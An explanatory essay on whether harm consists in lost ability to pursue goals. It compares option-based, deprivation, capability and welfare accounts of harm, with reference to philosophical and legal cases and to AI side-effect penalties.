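# Do people judge harm by the loss of ability to pursue goals?

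## What it means to say that harm is lost ability

Under an option-based account of harm, an event harms a person by reducing what they can do or achieve. On this view, a broken leg is bad for someone because it keeps them from walking and working, and a theft is bad because the victim can no longer buy things with the money. The account covers many kinds of harm, and people can apply it without first deciding which goals a person ought to have.

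The view matters outside philosophy because some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers want to build it into machines. They propose subtracting a side-effect penalty from an AI system's reward to discourage unwanted changes to the world, and they would base the penalty on losses in what can still be achieved. The case for this rests partly on a claim about people. In *Deducing Impact* (2019), the AI researcher Alex Turner asked readers to explain why some events feel like big deals. In the next essay of the series, he answered that they change how well we can get what we want.

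If people judge harm by lost ability, penalizing a machine for reducing people's abilities targets what they object to. Otherwise, the machine could hurt someone badly without removing any of their options and receive no penalty. It could also receive a large penalty for removing an option that nobody would miss.

### Four accounts of harm

In *What is Harming?*, the philosopher Molly Gardner borrows two terms from the legal theorist Victor Tadros. The "currency" of harm is whatever about you or your life suffers when you are harmed. The "measure" is the comparison that makes a state of affairs a harm, such as its being worse than before or worse than it would have been. Gardner complains that philosophers often conflate the two. The view that harm is lost ability is a proposal about the currency, and its main rivals propose different currencies.

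On the option-based account, harm is a loss of ability. Ability could be measured by counting a person's options or by attainable value, meaning how well the person's goals could be met by the best plan still open to them. Either way, an option can matter even if the person never takes it up. The philosopher John Kleinig came close to this account in 1978, when he tied harm to interests that are, in a phrase Gardner quotes, "indispensable to the pursuit and fulfilment of characteristically human interests".

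The deprivation account is the view that an event is bad for a person because it takes away goods they would otherwise have had. Philosophers developed it to answer Epicurus, who argued that everything good or bad lies in sensation, that death ends sensation, and that death is therefore nothing to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) illustrates the reply with Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25 and would otherwise have had 25 good years followed by five bad ones. Her death is bad for her because her life as a whole contains less good than it would have if she had lived. If those 25 years would have been miserable enough, the same death would have been good for her. The account is neutral about which things are good, so ability could be one of them. But it counts the goods Hilda would have had, whereas the option-based account counts what she could have had.

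The capability account comes from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who were mostly writing about poverty and justice. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as travelling or being well nourished, and a capability is the real freedom to achieve it, which requires more than permission. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), a citizen with the legal right to vote lacks the capability because she lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no way of getting there. Another citizen who could easily vote but stays at home has the capability without the functioning. Applied to harm, the approach treats harm as a loss of capability. This is close to the option-based account but differs in two ways. Functionings include states as well as activities, so freedom from pain can be one of them.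 And some capabilities hardly matter, such as being able to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid, so someone has to decide which ones to count.

On the welfare account, harm is a fall in how well a life goes. Its supporters disagree about whether to measure this by feelings, satisfied desires, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. Gardner defends a strong version, on which all setbacks to well-being are harms and nothing else is. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* defines harming as adversely affecting well-being. On this account, options matter when they make a life go better, so losing an option that would never have made any difference to someone's life does not harm them.

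### Worse than what?

Most of these accounts need a baseline, the state of affairs with which the actual outcome is compared. The best-known choice is the counterfactual comparative account: an event harms someone if they would have been better off had it not happened. As a formula, for an event *e* and a person *S*,

harm of *e* to *S* = (how well off *S* would have been without *e*) − (how well off *S* is with *e*).

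An event is a harm if the result is positive and a benefit if it is negative. The formula usually uses welfare, but attainable value or capability can take its place. It gives the net effect of an event's gains and losses. A footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal may be better off overall, as Unruh (2022) points out in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, but the twisted ankle is still a harm in one respect.

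Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into an equation that a machine could use. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20. Both leave 80 per cent alive, but they differ in whether they kill patients who would have lived without treatment. Treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the 20 per cent killed by Treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, so the probability that Treatment 2 harms a given patient is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. It also saves 40 per cent who would have died, against 30 per cent for Treatment 1, so the net gain over no treatment is 0.3 in both cases.

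For an action *a* with an observed outcome, their equation averages over what might have happened under a default action:

harm of *a* = expected value of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility).

The "max" keeps a benefit in one possible outcome from cancelling a harm in another. They then subtract this harm, multiplied by a number λ, from the utility the machine maximises, so a larger λ makes the machine give up more utility to avoid harm. A designer can therefore penalise harm without accepting that harm is lost ability. The method is demanding, though, because the machine needs a causal model of the situation and the person's own utility function.

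The other obvious baseline is the person's past condition. It often agrees with the counterfactual baseline. Someone who breaks a healthy leg is worse off than before, and worse off than they would have been without the accident. The two baselines give different results when the person's condition was already going to change. Suppose someone stops a surgeon from curing your blindness. You are no worse off than you were yesterday, but Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, holds that you have plainly been harmed, which fits the counterfactual baseline. Unruh describes the opposite case, in which a doctor gives a dying patient a drug that slows her decline. The patient is worse off than before, but the doctor has helped her. Unruh still uses the past baseline to judge that the patient is suffering a harm, but treats whether the doctor harmed her as a separate question, and answers no. Zhou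 (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends the past baseline for the second question too, provided that the event caused the decline.

Both baselines have problems. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, lists five serious objections to the counterfactual baseline alone and tries to answer them. Northcott thinks no single comparison is right. An event that harms you relative to one alternative may not harm you relative to another, and context determines which alternative people have in mind. A machine cannot rely on context so easily. Richens and colleagues have to specify a default action, and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a model that includes a default utility between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose these defaults, and a measure of lost options also needs a baseline.

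### A narrow reading and a broad one

Pain is the awkward case for the view that harm is lost ability. A migraine stops people working, but it also hurts, and most people would say the pain is bad even if the person had no work to do. There are two ways to respond.

On the narrow reading, harm is the loss of ability to act and reach goals. Pain itself doesn't count, so a migraine is harmful only because of the hours it takes away. On the broad reading, harm is any reduction in how well people could get what they want. One thing people want is to be free of pain, so the pain of the migraine counts directly as harm.

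The broad reading is much easier to believe because it rules out so little. It can count grief, humiliation, boredom and a friend's secret contempt as harms, since each leaves some want less satisfied. A reader of *Attainable Utility Theory*, the essay that gives the answer to the exercise, had trouble seeing its central claim as anything more than a tautology. Turner replied that "the claim is tautological, after all", and defended it as a useful correction to earlier work that had concentrated on broken vases and other changes to objects. It may well be useful for that. But an experimenter who found that people call a painful, otherwise inconsequential event harmful would learn nothing about the broad reading, because it already includes the want to avoid pain.

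The narrow reading is wrong if people regularly see harm where no ability has been lost, or see no harm where a valuable one has. It is therefore the reading to test, and evidence for the broad reading should not count as support for it. The broad reading is nearly true by definition, but not entirely, because it makes harm depend on what a person could get, which may differ from what they actually get.

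### Mara's three jobs

Mara can take any of three jobs, worth 10, 8 and 3 to her. She does not know about the first, so she takes the job worth 8. Now consider four separate events, each starting from that same position:

- **A.** The job worth 3 disappears.
- **B.** The job worth 10 disappears.
- **C.** The job worth 8 disappears, and she takes the one worth 3.
- **D.** She has a week of pain, which costs her 1 and closes no job.

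| Event | Change in number of jobs open | Change in best attainable value | Change in value actually reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −5 |
| D | 0 | 0 (narrow) or −1 (broad) | −1 |

No event counts as a loss on all three measures. Counting jobs makes A, B and C equally harmful, which is hard to accept, since A removes a job Mara had already passed over. Best attainable value makes B the worst of the four, although Mara never finds out and her life goes on exactly as it would have. Value reached, the measure used in a welfare account, makes C by far the worst. A deprivation account gives the same result for B and C, because Mara was never going to take the job worth 10, so losing it deprives her of nothing she would have had, while losing the job worth 8 leaves her with 5 less.

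The zero for event C looks like a mistake. Mara has gone from a good job to a poor one, but her measured attainable value is unchanged because a better job still exists. An obvious fix is to treat a job she has never heard of as not really open to her, much as the polling station 200 kilometres away is not really open to the voter. Then she starts with two jobs open to her and a best attainable value of 8, which event B leaves unchanged and event C lowers by 5.

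The repair works, but it removes much of the difference between the option-based account and the welfare account. Attainable value now matches value reached in A, B and C, because Mara takes the best job she knows about. For anyone who chooses that way, in an example this simple, the two accounts will agree about lost jobs, leaving only row D in dispute. There the narrow reading gives 0 for a week that she would plainly rather not have had. It is also unclear whose knowledge a machine should use. A machine that had information about all three jobs and scored only the best of them would record no loss if Mara's current job were taken away.

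The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. Suppose a job worth 12 was due to open next month and Mara would have heard about it, but someone blocks it. She has lost nothing compared with the past, but her best attainable value is lower than it would have been, by 2 if we count the job she does not know about and by 4 if we do not.

### What would count as evidence

Philosophers' cases can show that a definition contradicts itself or has implications its own defenders would not want to accept. They are weaker evidence about people in general, since a philosopher's verdict on a case is only one person's judgment. Experiments with vignettes, short written cases that participants read and judge, give better evidence of this kind. An experimenter could describe event B to one group and event C to another and ask both whether Mara suffered a harm. That would show how people apply the word,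 but not how much they would mind if the event happened to them.

Choices are more direct evidence of what people mind. Someone who pays to keep open a job offer they will never accept seems either to value the option itself or to be making a mistake, and an experiment has to distinguish these explanations. Even if they value the option, they may not regard losing it as a harm. Reports from people who have lost abilities are useful because mood or life satisfaction may partly or fully recover after a lasting change in circumstances (psychologists call this adaptation) while the ability stays lost. But the reports are hard to interpret because, as Sen observed, people living in deprivation may lower their expectations to cope, so a contented answer does not prove that nothing is missing. Court decisions show which losses a legal system will compensate and the reasons courts give, but they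 also reflect rules about proof and about who should pay, which have little to do with what harm is.

Much of this evidence is easy to misread because judging an act wrong differs from judging that someone was harmed. Gardner gives the example of a stranger who scratches your car door without anyone ever discovering it. In Gardner's view, the stranger may have wronged you but has not harmed you. Conversely, Unruh mentions a lorry driver who takes every precaution and still runs over a child who jumps into the road. The child is harmed, but the driver may not be to blame.

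People's judgments of harm and wrongness also influence each other. According to *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, a psychological account of moral judgment, acts that seem harmful come to seem wrong, and acts that seem wrong come to seem harmful. Psychologists still debate when people judge a harmful act to be wrong, as Kürthy and Sousa (2024) do in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*. If a rival had got Mara's job withdrawn by lying about her, participants would probably condemn the rival, and their condemnation could affect what they said about the harm to Mara, even though she would be exactly as badly off if her employer had closed the same post for lack of money.

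## Legal philosophers on harm as the loss of options

Legal philosophers have a practical reason to define harm, because many of them think preventing it is the state's main justification for coercing people. The classic version of this idea is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty*. It allows society to use power against a person's will only "to prevent harm to others", and the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, the state may stop a man from beating someone up or stealing from them, but not from smashing his own property, even if the thought of it offends someone else.

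Mill's harm principle rules out hardly any laws if every disappointment counts as harm, but a great many if only injury and theft do. Several of Mill's successors have connected harm to the loss of options, and they explain their reasons in more detail than most people who use the word. But they were also deciding what the law should punish, and a definition that suits that purpose may leave out things that most people would call harm.

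### Interests and the options that serve them

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg treated harm as a setback to interests. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, he explains that people have an interest in something when they gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Welfare interests are interests in the means to almost any goal, such as health and enough money. Ulterior interests are interests in long-term goals themselves, such as writing a book or raising a family. A broken leg sets back a welfare interest whatever the victim wants to do with her life, while a fire that destroys a novelist's only manuscript sets back an ulterior one.

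Wanting something does not by itself create an interest in it. Many football fans badly want their team to win, but Feinberg thinks few of them have a stake in the result unless they have bet on the match, so a defeat does not harm them. Tahzib's *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* lists other things that Feinberg's later work does not count as harms, including minor hurts, anxiety and boredom. Feinberg's view is much stricter than the broad reading of the option-based account, which counts boredom as a harm.

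Feinberg's definition covers more than lost ability. He thinks someone who maims a child also harms the child's loving parent, because the child's well-being is one of the parent's goals. The parent may still be able to do everything she could before.

The argument from interests to options has four steps:

1. An event harms a person if it sets back one of their interests.
2. Everyone has an interest in the means to almost any goal.
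3. Having certain options open is one of those means.
4. So closing such an option harms a person, even if they have not yet decided to use it.

The third step needs a way to tell important options from trivial ones. In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, Feinberg (1978) uses fecundity, the degree to which an option leads to other options. A driving licence is more fecund than a permit to park in one particular street because it makes thousands of journeys possible. Fecundity also helps to settle conflicts between people. Taking someone's car in an emergency strands the owner for a while, but it may be the lesser evil if the owner loses the less fecund liberty.

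Weighing options by their fecundity, or how many further options they lead to, improves on simply counting them. The worst of Mara's three jobs might still matter to her if it were the only one that led to a career. But fecundity cannot be the whole measure, since an option that leads to fifty worthless options is not worth much. Feinberg also did not think that every interest was an interest in options. He treated liberty as a separate interest, alongside life, property and privacy. He thought that laws such as curfews closed more options, and more fecund ones, than they opened, and he argued that such a law could be justified only if it protected some interest other than liberty.

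### Opportunities that people are owed

Joseph Raz connected harm and options more directly, arguing in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that depriving people of opportunities, or of the ability to use them, is a way of harming them. He reasoned that people need an adequate range of worthwhile options to be autonomous, which means shaping their own lives through their choices. One of his examples is a man who has fallen into a pit. *Autonomy and Options*, a paper on how much choice people need, supposes that he fell through bad luck alone, without being tricked or forced. He still cannot live on his own terms, because his only remaining choices are trivial.

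An adequate range of options need not be the largest possible one. People who marry give up some future options, often to live as they want. Other options are so enticing that they draw people away from their own plans, as the sirens' songs would have drawn Ulysses. *Autonomy and Options* concludes that adding an enticing option can set back a person's autonomy. If so, removing one can help, and it would be wrong to count every lost option as a harm.

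Raz also comes closest to the narrow reading. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin (2012) finds it awkward that he accepts that pain and harm give people very similar reasons to act, yet denies that pain is a form of harm. Raz can consistently reply that something can be bad without being a harm. But then his exclusion of pain is partly a decision about how to use the word "harm", so it is poor evidence that people judge harm by lost options.

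Raz wanted to show that a government could promote good lives, for example by funding the arts, without breaking Mill's principle. Tahzib sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. An action harms someone if it violates a duty owed to them, including a duty to improve their situation.
2. The government has a duty to provide people with an adequate range of valuable options, because people have an interest in living autonomously.
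3. So a government that fails to provide those options harms people, and providing them is consistent with the harm principle.

The first premise adds another baseline, the condition a person should have been in. If a negligent doctor improves her patient's condition, but by less than she should have, on Raz's view she has harmed him, even though he is better off than before.

This makes the definition hard to apply without a theory of justice. You have to know what other people owed someone before you can tell whether that person was harmed, so you cannot use harm to work out what people owe each other. Tahzib shows how easily other political views can use the same kind of definition. A paternalist can say that the government owes people protection from their own weakness of will, so failing to require seat belts harms them. An inquisitor can say that people have an interest in salvation,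 so tolerating heresy harms them. Tahzib would exclude the inquisitor by requiring the underlying theory to be minimally plausible, but accepts that harm then explains almost nothing. Tahzib prefers this kind of definition to the alternatives, and proposes that philosophers argue directly about justice and largely stop talking about harm.

That conclusion counts against the claim that harm is lost ability, even if it suits political philosophers. If losing an option harms people only when someone owed it to them, losing an ability is not enough for harm. Mara still loses her job even if her employer has every right to close her post. Raz could drop the first premise and keep the simpler claim that taking away opportunities harms people. But a government that never provided an opportunity would then have taken nothing away, so his political argument would need another basis.

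### Conditions that people would not choose

Shiffrin's 1999 definition of harm, which Perry (2003) quotes at length in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, is based on the victim's will. Harm typically involves imposing a condition on a person that obstructs their efforts to make a life that is their own. More generally, it is a condition from which the person is reasonably alienated, or which conflicts strongly with what they would rationally will. Disabilities and illnesses usually fit both descriptions. Death is also a harm, unless the person rationally wills it, because it interferes so seriously with their agency.

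Shiffrin argues that pain is a harm because the sufferer must endure an "insistent, intrusive, and unpleasant presence" in her consciousness, even if it doesn't stop her from doing anything. She can therefore explain why a migraine would be bad on a day when the sufferer had nothing planned, which Raz cannot do without looking beyond harm. But her explanation depends on the pain conflicting with the sufferer's will, and someone can be in a condition she would never choose while keeping all her abilities.

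Shiffrin's account of harm also uses no baseline, because she thinks comparisons miss something important about it. If one person's well-being rises from *x* − 2 to *x* and another's falls from *x* + 2 to *x*, then on a comparative account the first has benefited and the second has suffered harm, although they are now equally well off. Shiffrin doubts that harm in this sense deserves the special moral concern people usually give harm. Perry answers with an example of two patients who have schizophrenia. Someone slightly relieves the first patient's severe case, and someone else worsens the second's mild case, until the two are about equally ill. It seems right to say that the first was helped and the second harmed, even if both now have an equal claim to treatment.

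Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, raises several cases against defining harm by the will:

- Mice probably have no wills, but people can harm them.
- Someone breaks your arm while you are unconscious and restores it before you wake. Your will never comes into it, unless it includes what you would have objected to had you been awake.
- Bob is so depressed that he wants nothing at all, and someone breaks his arm.
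- A brain injury reduces a genius to average intelligence and gives her average wishes to match.
- A parent orders a child to stop playing in the mud. The child is furious but has suffered no harm.

The cases of Bob and the genius support the option-based account, since each of them loses an ability whether or not they mind. The mouse also loses abilities if injured. The child in the mud is a problem for both accounts, because the order goes against her will and takes away something she could have done. If Rabenberg is right that breaking the arm harmed its owner even though it healed before she woke, that case is also a problem for both accounts, because she lost the use of her arm only while she could not have used it anyway.

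### Three cases about lost options

Perry is the most useful of these writers for judging whether people see harm as lost ability, because he sets out to describe the ordinary concept. He also takes seriously the possibility that autonomy underlies all harm. In his view, an event harms someone only if it leaves one of their interests worse off than before, though a worsening may still not be a harm. Feinberg had compared the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. Perry tests both comparisons on cases taken mostly from Feinberg.

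A gang abducts a model the day before the Miss America pageant, where she would have won a million dollars. Feinberg thought that she was no worse off than before the abduction, and concluded that only a comparison with what would have happened without the abduction could explain the harm. Perry disagrees, because she had the option of entering the pageant before the abduction and did not have it afterwards. He argues that losing this option set back her autonomy, which was itself a harm, and that she lost the prize as a consequence.

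Perry treats an option as something a person already has, so losing future winnings counts as a present loss. Shiffrin is suspicious of this kind of move. She imagines that Harry is about to save her and you stop him. One could say that she is worse off than before because she used to be about to be saved, but then the past baseline is really a counterfactual one, since it depends on what would have happened if you hadn't stopped him. Perry's claim about the contestant is easier to defend, since she could already have travelled to the pageant. Still, the further an option lies in the future, the harder it is to say what the person had before losing it.

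The harm does not depend on anyone having done wrong. Suppose a man innocently tells the contestant that the pageant is in Atlantic City, when that year it is in Houston, and she misses it. Perry thinks he has harmed her without violating any of her rights. In a third version, the chief executive cancels the pageant because it is short of money. The contestant again loses the option of competing, and she may lose the same million dollars, but Perry says it is not entirely clear that she has suffered harm, at least in the way she would have if someone had kept her out of a contest that others were free to enter.

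Perry calls the point speculative, but it matters to anyone measuring harm by lost options. The contestant's attainable value falls by the same amount in all three versions, so if people see more harm in the abduction than in the cancellation, they must be responding to something besides the size of that loss. Part of the difference may be the detention, which Perry regards as a harm in itself. The innocent misdirection is a better comparison with the cancellation because nobody detains her, and Perry still finds the misdirection easier to call a harm.

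In the doomed flight case, a taxi driver taking a passenger to the airport drives negligently and hits another car. The passenger breaks his leg and misses his flight, which crashes and kills everyone on board. Intuitively, the driver harmed him. But if the driver had been careful, the passenger would have died, so the accident made him better off on the counterfactual baseline.

Feinberg answered that the passenger was harmed because he was worse off for the short time between the accident and the crash. Perry sees no reason to limit the comparison to that interval, since even before the plane crashed the passenger was better off, all things considered, for having missed it. He adds a case with no such interval. Someone's fire burns down a house at the exact moment when a second fire would have reached it, had the first not used up some of the fuel in its path. The owner was never worse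 off than he would have been without the first fire, yet Perry thinks it plainly wrong to say that this fire did him no harm.

On the option-based account, whether the passenger was harmed depends on the baseline. Missing the flight preserved every option he has had since, so he has far more options than he would have had otherwise, but compared with that morning he has lost the use of a leg. The case is therefore an objection to the counterfactual baseline rather than to counting options, and a welfare account that used the same baseline would face the same objection.

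In one example, a rescuer can save a woman's life only by breaking her arm. Feinberg held that the rescuer did not harm her on balance, because the benefit outweighed the injury. Perry agrees with Shiffrin that the broken arm is still a harm, which saving her life may justify. On this view, harms and benefits do not cancel out. An option-based account that counted only net changes would not count the broken arm as a harm, since the woman has far more options alive than dead. But its defenders could count the lost use of her arm separately and reach the same verdict as Perry.

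### Whether autonomy can explain every harm

Feinberg was willing to weigh the arm against the life because he thought that a person's interests add up to one overall interest. Perry considers two candidates for this overall interest, welfare and autonomy, and thinks autonomy is the more likely. This would support the option-based account, because if every harm were ultimately a setback to autonomy, and autonomy consisted largely in having options, then harm would consist largely in losing them. But Perry gives two reasons for rejecting the claim that every harm is a setback to autonomy.

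The way people count harms is only weak evidence against the option-based account. Someone who breaks an arm and a leg has two injuries, and people usually treat them as two harms, even though both affect much the same interests. But a person can also lose two abilities, so counting the harms separately is little evidence of what they have in common.

The other reason is stronger. Physical injuries alone can set back a person's freedom of movement, health, bodily integrity, freedom from pain and freedom from distress, and people also have interests in dignity, privacy and property. Perry sees no good reason to think that all of these interests can be reduced to one. He accepts that they overlap. Privacy, for instance, lets people act unobserved. But deliberately humiliating someone may leave all of their options intact, and Perry thinks the humiliation is a distinctive kind of harm.

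Perry does not prove that no reduction could work, but he puts the burden on anyone who proposes one. They would have to explain why pain and humiliation are harms without simply adding the desire to avoid them to a person's goals, since that would return to the broad reading. Perry's list is also compatible with the weaker claim that losing valuable options is one important kind of harm, and his treatment of the abducted contestant depends on that claim.

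### Freedom infringed without harm

If losing freedom always meant suffering harm, every trespass would be harmful. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out. He naps in your bed on sheets he brought with him and leaves no trace, and you never find out. Ripstein thinks the stranger has done you no harm, but has wronged you by using your home without your permission.

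Perry also accepts that some trespasses are harmless, and credits the point to the legal scholar John Goldberg. Perry thinks people have an interest in keeping others off their land mainly because it protects other interests, such as privacy and autonomy, and a trespass may not affect any of them. He makes a similar point about promises. Suppose someone promises you that she will turn a pirouette at a certain time, but doesn't. You never learn whether she did it, and you made no plans that depended on it. She has violated your right, but Perry finds it very implausible that she has harmed you.

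Whether the nap counts against the option-based account depends on what counts as an option. If control over who sleeps in your bed that afternoon is an option, you have lost one, and the account has to call the nap harmful. But you can still do everything you planned to do, so your attainable value has not changed, and by that measure the nap did no harm. The stranger infringes your freedom to decide what happens to your things, and you can lose that freedom without becoming less able to reach your goals.

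### Whether a risk is already a harm

John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher who defends a right against being put at risk, argues that imposing a risk on people narrows the range of options they can safely take, so they lose something even if the harm never happens. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, gives the example of an area where walking carries a 59 per cent risk of injury, which will lead some people to stop walking there.

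The people who stay away have lost something, but they lose it because they believe the area is dangerous. A false rumour would keep them away too. Someone who knows nothing about the danger may walk through and get home unhurt, having done what she meant to do. Oberdiek can reply that she no longer had the option of walking there safely. But if that means only that the walk was risky, it does not explain why the risk was a loss to her. Another problem is that driving, eating and even talking can carry some risk, and most of these risks are too small to make anyone change their plans.

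Perry denies that a risk is a harm in itself. He distinguishes core interests, such as not being injured, from secondary interests that help protect them. Everyone has a secondary interest in others not trying to injure them and not exposing them to danger. If someone tries to injure you but fails, and causes you no fright or indignity, Perry thinks you have suffered no harm, though you may still have had a right that they not try.

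Placani thinks that Perry goes too far, but her argument does not depend on lost options. She considers people who raise someone's risk of harm without that person's consent and in order to bring the harm about. She argues that such an act can deny the victim's moral status and so set back their interest in dignity, in which case the risk is itself a harm. Her argument does not cover most of the risks that people impose on one another, including those from careless driving. It also gives a reason to think that some harms have little to do with options, because the insult to the victim's dignity would be the same even if the victim had no other options.

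Anyone who measures harm by attainable value has to decide whether exposure to a risk is itself a harm. Suppose that walking through Placani's dangerous area is worth 10 to a woman, a detour is worth 6, and an injury would subtract 100. At a 59 per cent risk, the expected value of walking through is 10 − 0.59 × 100 = −49. Her best plan is now the detour, so her expected attainable value has fallen from 10 to 6. If she knows nothing of the danger and gets through unhurt, she ends up with the 10 she would have had anyway. On an option-based account that uses expected values, she has still lost 4, whereas Perry would find no harm. An account that uses actual outcomes would give the same answer as Perry's, but nobody could tell whether the risk had reduced her attainable value until the outcome was known.

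## Cases on which the accounts of harm disagree

If harm is the loss of ability, death should clearly be a harm, because it removes every option a person has. Epicurus thought that death harms nobody, and most of the philosophers who answered him appealed to the goods a dead person misses rather than the options she loses. These two explanations of why death is harmful lead to different conclusions about the deaths of newborns and of people whose lives have become unbearable.

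### What death takes away

Epicurus left several steps of his argument unstated, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fills them in. Slightly simplified, the argument is:

1. Only pleasant experiences are good in themselves for a person, and only painful ones are bad in themselves.
2. Anything else is bad for her only if it causes her to have something that is bad in itself.
3. Being dead is not an experience, and it causes none, because the person no longer exists.
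4. So being dead is not bad for her.

The conclusion is about being dead, so dying may still be bad because it can hurt. Defenders of the deprivation account, such as Thomas Nagel, Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley, reject the second step. An anaesthetic is good for someone about to have surgery because it prevents pain, and the same dose would be bad for him if it made him sleep through a celebration, though it need not cause him any feeling in either case.

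Nagel (1970), in *Death*, also attacks the first step. He thinks that a man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back has suffered a misfortune even if he never finds out. He argues that people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because betrayal is bad, and that it would be odd to say it is bad only because discovering it makes them unhappy. This would be an unfelt harm, one that never affects the victim's experience. Experimenters have since put similar cases to members of the public. The betrayed man may keep every ability he had. An option-based account can explain his misfortune only if he has lost an option, such as calling on his friends for help.

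Epicureans also ask when the dead person is worse off. Bradley answers that she is worse off during the years she would have enjoyed. Feldman thinks there need be no such time, because it is timelessly true that her life contains less good than it otherwise would have. One objection to Bradley's answer, given in the encyclopedia, is that a corpse has no level of well-being at all, not even zero. Schramme (2021), in *Can We Measure the Badness of Death for the Person who Dies?*, objects to giving death the value zero, because doing so implies that some lives fall below zero and are not worth living, which conflicts with how people living such lives rate them.

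If we measure harm by counting options, we can assess death without saying how well off a dead person is, because she has no options. But death is then the worst possible outcome for everyone, including a patient in agony with no prospect of relief. On the deprivation account, death can be good for her.

Some philosophers would still count her death as a harm. Stephan Blatti, in *Death's Distinctive Harm*, agrees that suicide can be rational and euthanasia justifiable, but argues that death harms people even in these cases by restricting their autonomy. Someone who holds an option-based account can easily accept this view, but still has to weigh the restriction against the relief from pain, and on the narrow reading the relief has no weight of its own.

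Nagel's own explanation often sounds option-based. He imagines a brain injury that reduces an intelligent adult to the state of a contented infant, with a custodian to satisfy his few remaining desires. The man does not mind his condition, but Nagel still calls the injury a catastrophe because of who the man was and "the person he could be now". Anyone who measures harm by lost ability will also count the injury as a catastrophe.

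Nagel doubts that lost possibilities explain everything about death. In a footnote, he considers a case suggested by Robert Nozick, in which people hatch from spores that have existed for ages. Someone who hatches late has missed thousands of years of possible life. Nagel thinks she might regret this, but not in the way people dread death. If he is right, equal losses of possible life can matter differently depending on whether they lie in the past or the future.

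It is also hard to say which missing possibilities count as harms. Most people would have had more good things in their lives if they had been geniuses, yet few would say that their ordinary intelligence harms them. An option-based account with a past baseline easily explains this, because they never had a genius's abilities to lose. But it also implies that someone born blind has suffered no harm, which is much harder to accept.

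The deprivation account has an awkward result about age, too. A newborn loses more years than a 25-year-old, so her death should be worse for her. Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), avoids this by discounting the lost future according to how weakly the victim is tied to it by memory, intention and character. Suppose that a newborn would have had 80 good years and a 25-year-old 55, and that the strength of their ties to those years is 0.1 and 0.9. The discounted losses are 80 × 0.1 = 8 and 55 × 0.9 = 49.5, so the adult's death is worse. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

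Counting options cannot produce this discount, because a newborn has more possible futures than anyone else. Attainable value can produce it if it measures how well a person could meet the goals she has now, since a newborn has hardly any. But by that measure, blinding a newborn would also be almost harmless. The best reply is to include the goals she will have later if she lives. Blinding her then counts as a harm because it frustrates those later goals, while her death is still discounted because a child who dies never acquires them.

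### Death as an interruption

Some philosophers think the deprivation account leaves out what death does to people as agents, who set goals and pursue them. Burri (2014), in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, imagines a woman choosing between living ten more years and living twenty, where her life as a whole will have the same value either way. The deprivation account implies that she should be indifferent, but she would clearly prefer twenty, because she would have time to start a family or retrain as a vet. Burri compares time to a painter's canvas, which is worth having before the painter has decided what to paint, and health to the painter's colours.

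This is the most direct argument that death is bad because it removes options. But it depends on a preference that may have another source. It is hard to believe that ten extra years would add nothing to the value of a life, so someone who prefers them may be tacitly assuming that they would add something.

Burri's other reason has more to do with futile effort than with options. Sally has a miserable life and dies with her projects unfinished. Burri thinks her death was bad for her in one respect, because it made her earlier efforts futile, even if she would have suffered terribly and never finished the projects had she lived. Attainable value cannot account for this, because Sally was never going to be able to finish the projects, so death did not take that ability from her.

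David Furley and Martha Nussbaum also explain the badness of death by its interruption of long-term projects. One objection is that someone else may finish the work. Demirli (2025), in *The Cost of Dying*, replies that some projects matter to people because they do them themselves. If a climber dies before reaching a summit, her friends cannot reach it for her, although they may be able to finish raising the money for a hospital she wanted built. The option-based account can explain the loss of the climb, because she lost her own ability to complete it, but it cannot explain Burri's further idea that her months of training became a waste.

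### Fasting, starving and getting used to less

In his best-known argument for paying attention to freedom, Sen compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both are undernourished, perhaps equally, but only the person who is fasting could eat. We would miss this difference if we looked only at their functionings, so Sen looks at the capability set, which Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes as the combinations of functionings a person is free to choose from. The combinations matter because someone may be able to afford enough food or decent housing, but not both.

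Suppose that a thief empties the larder of a woman on hunger strike, and she does not find out. She eats as little as before and feels no different, but she has lost the capability to eat. She may also be worse off by her own goals, because refusing food is a protest only while there is food to refuse. The theft is a loss on an option-based account but not on a welfare account based on feelings.

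Sen declined to fix a list of the capabilities that matter and left the choice to public debate. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with other people; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that a just society would bring everyone up to a threshold for each, and that having plenty of one does not make up for having too little of another.

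Nussbaum's list of central capabilities lets an account of harm as lost options exclude trivial losses. But the list covers more than the ability to pursue goals, since it includes being able to avoid pain that does no good and being able to love and grieve. If people regard losing capabilities on the list as harm, they may be responding to the importance of health and friendship rather than to the loss of ability itself.

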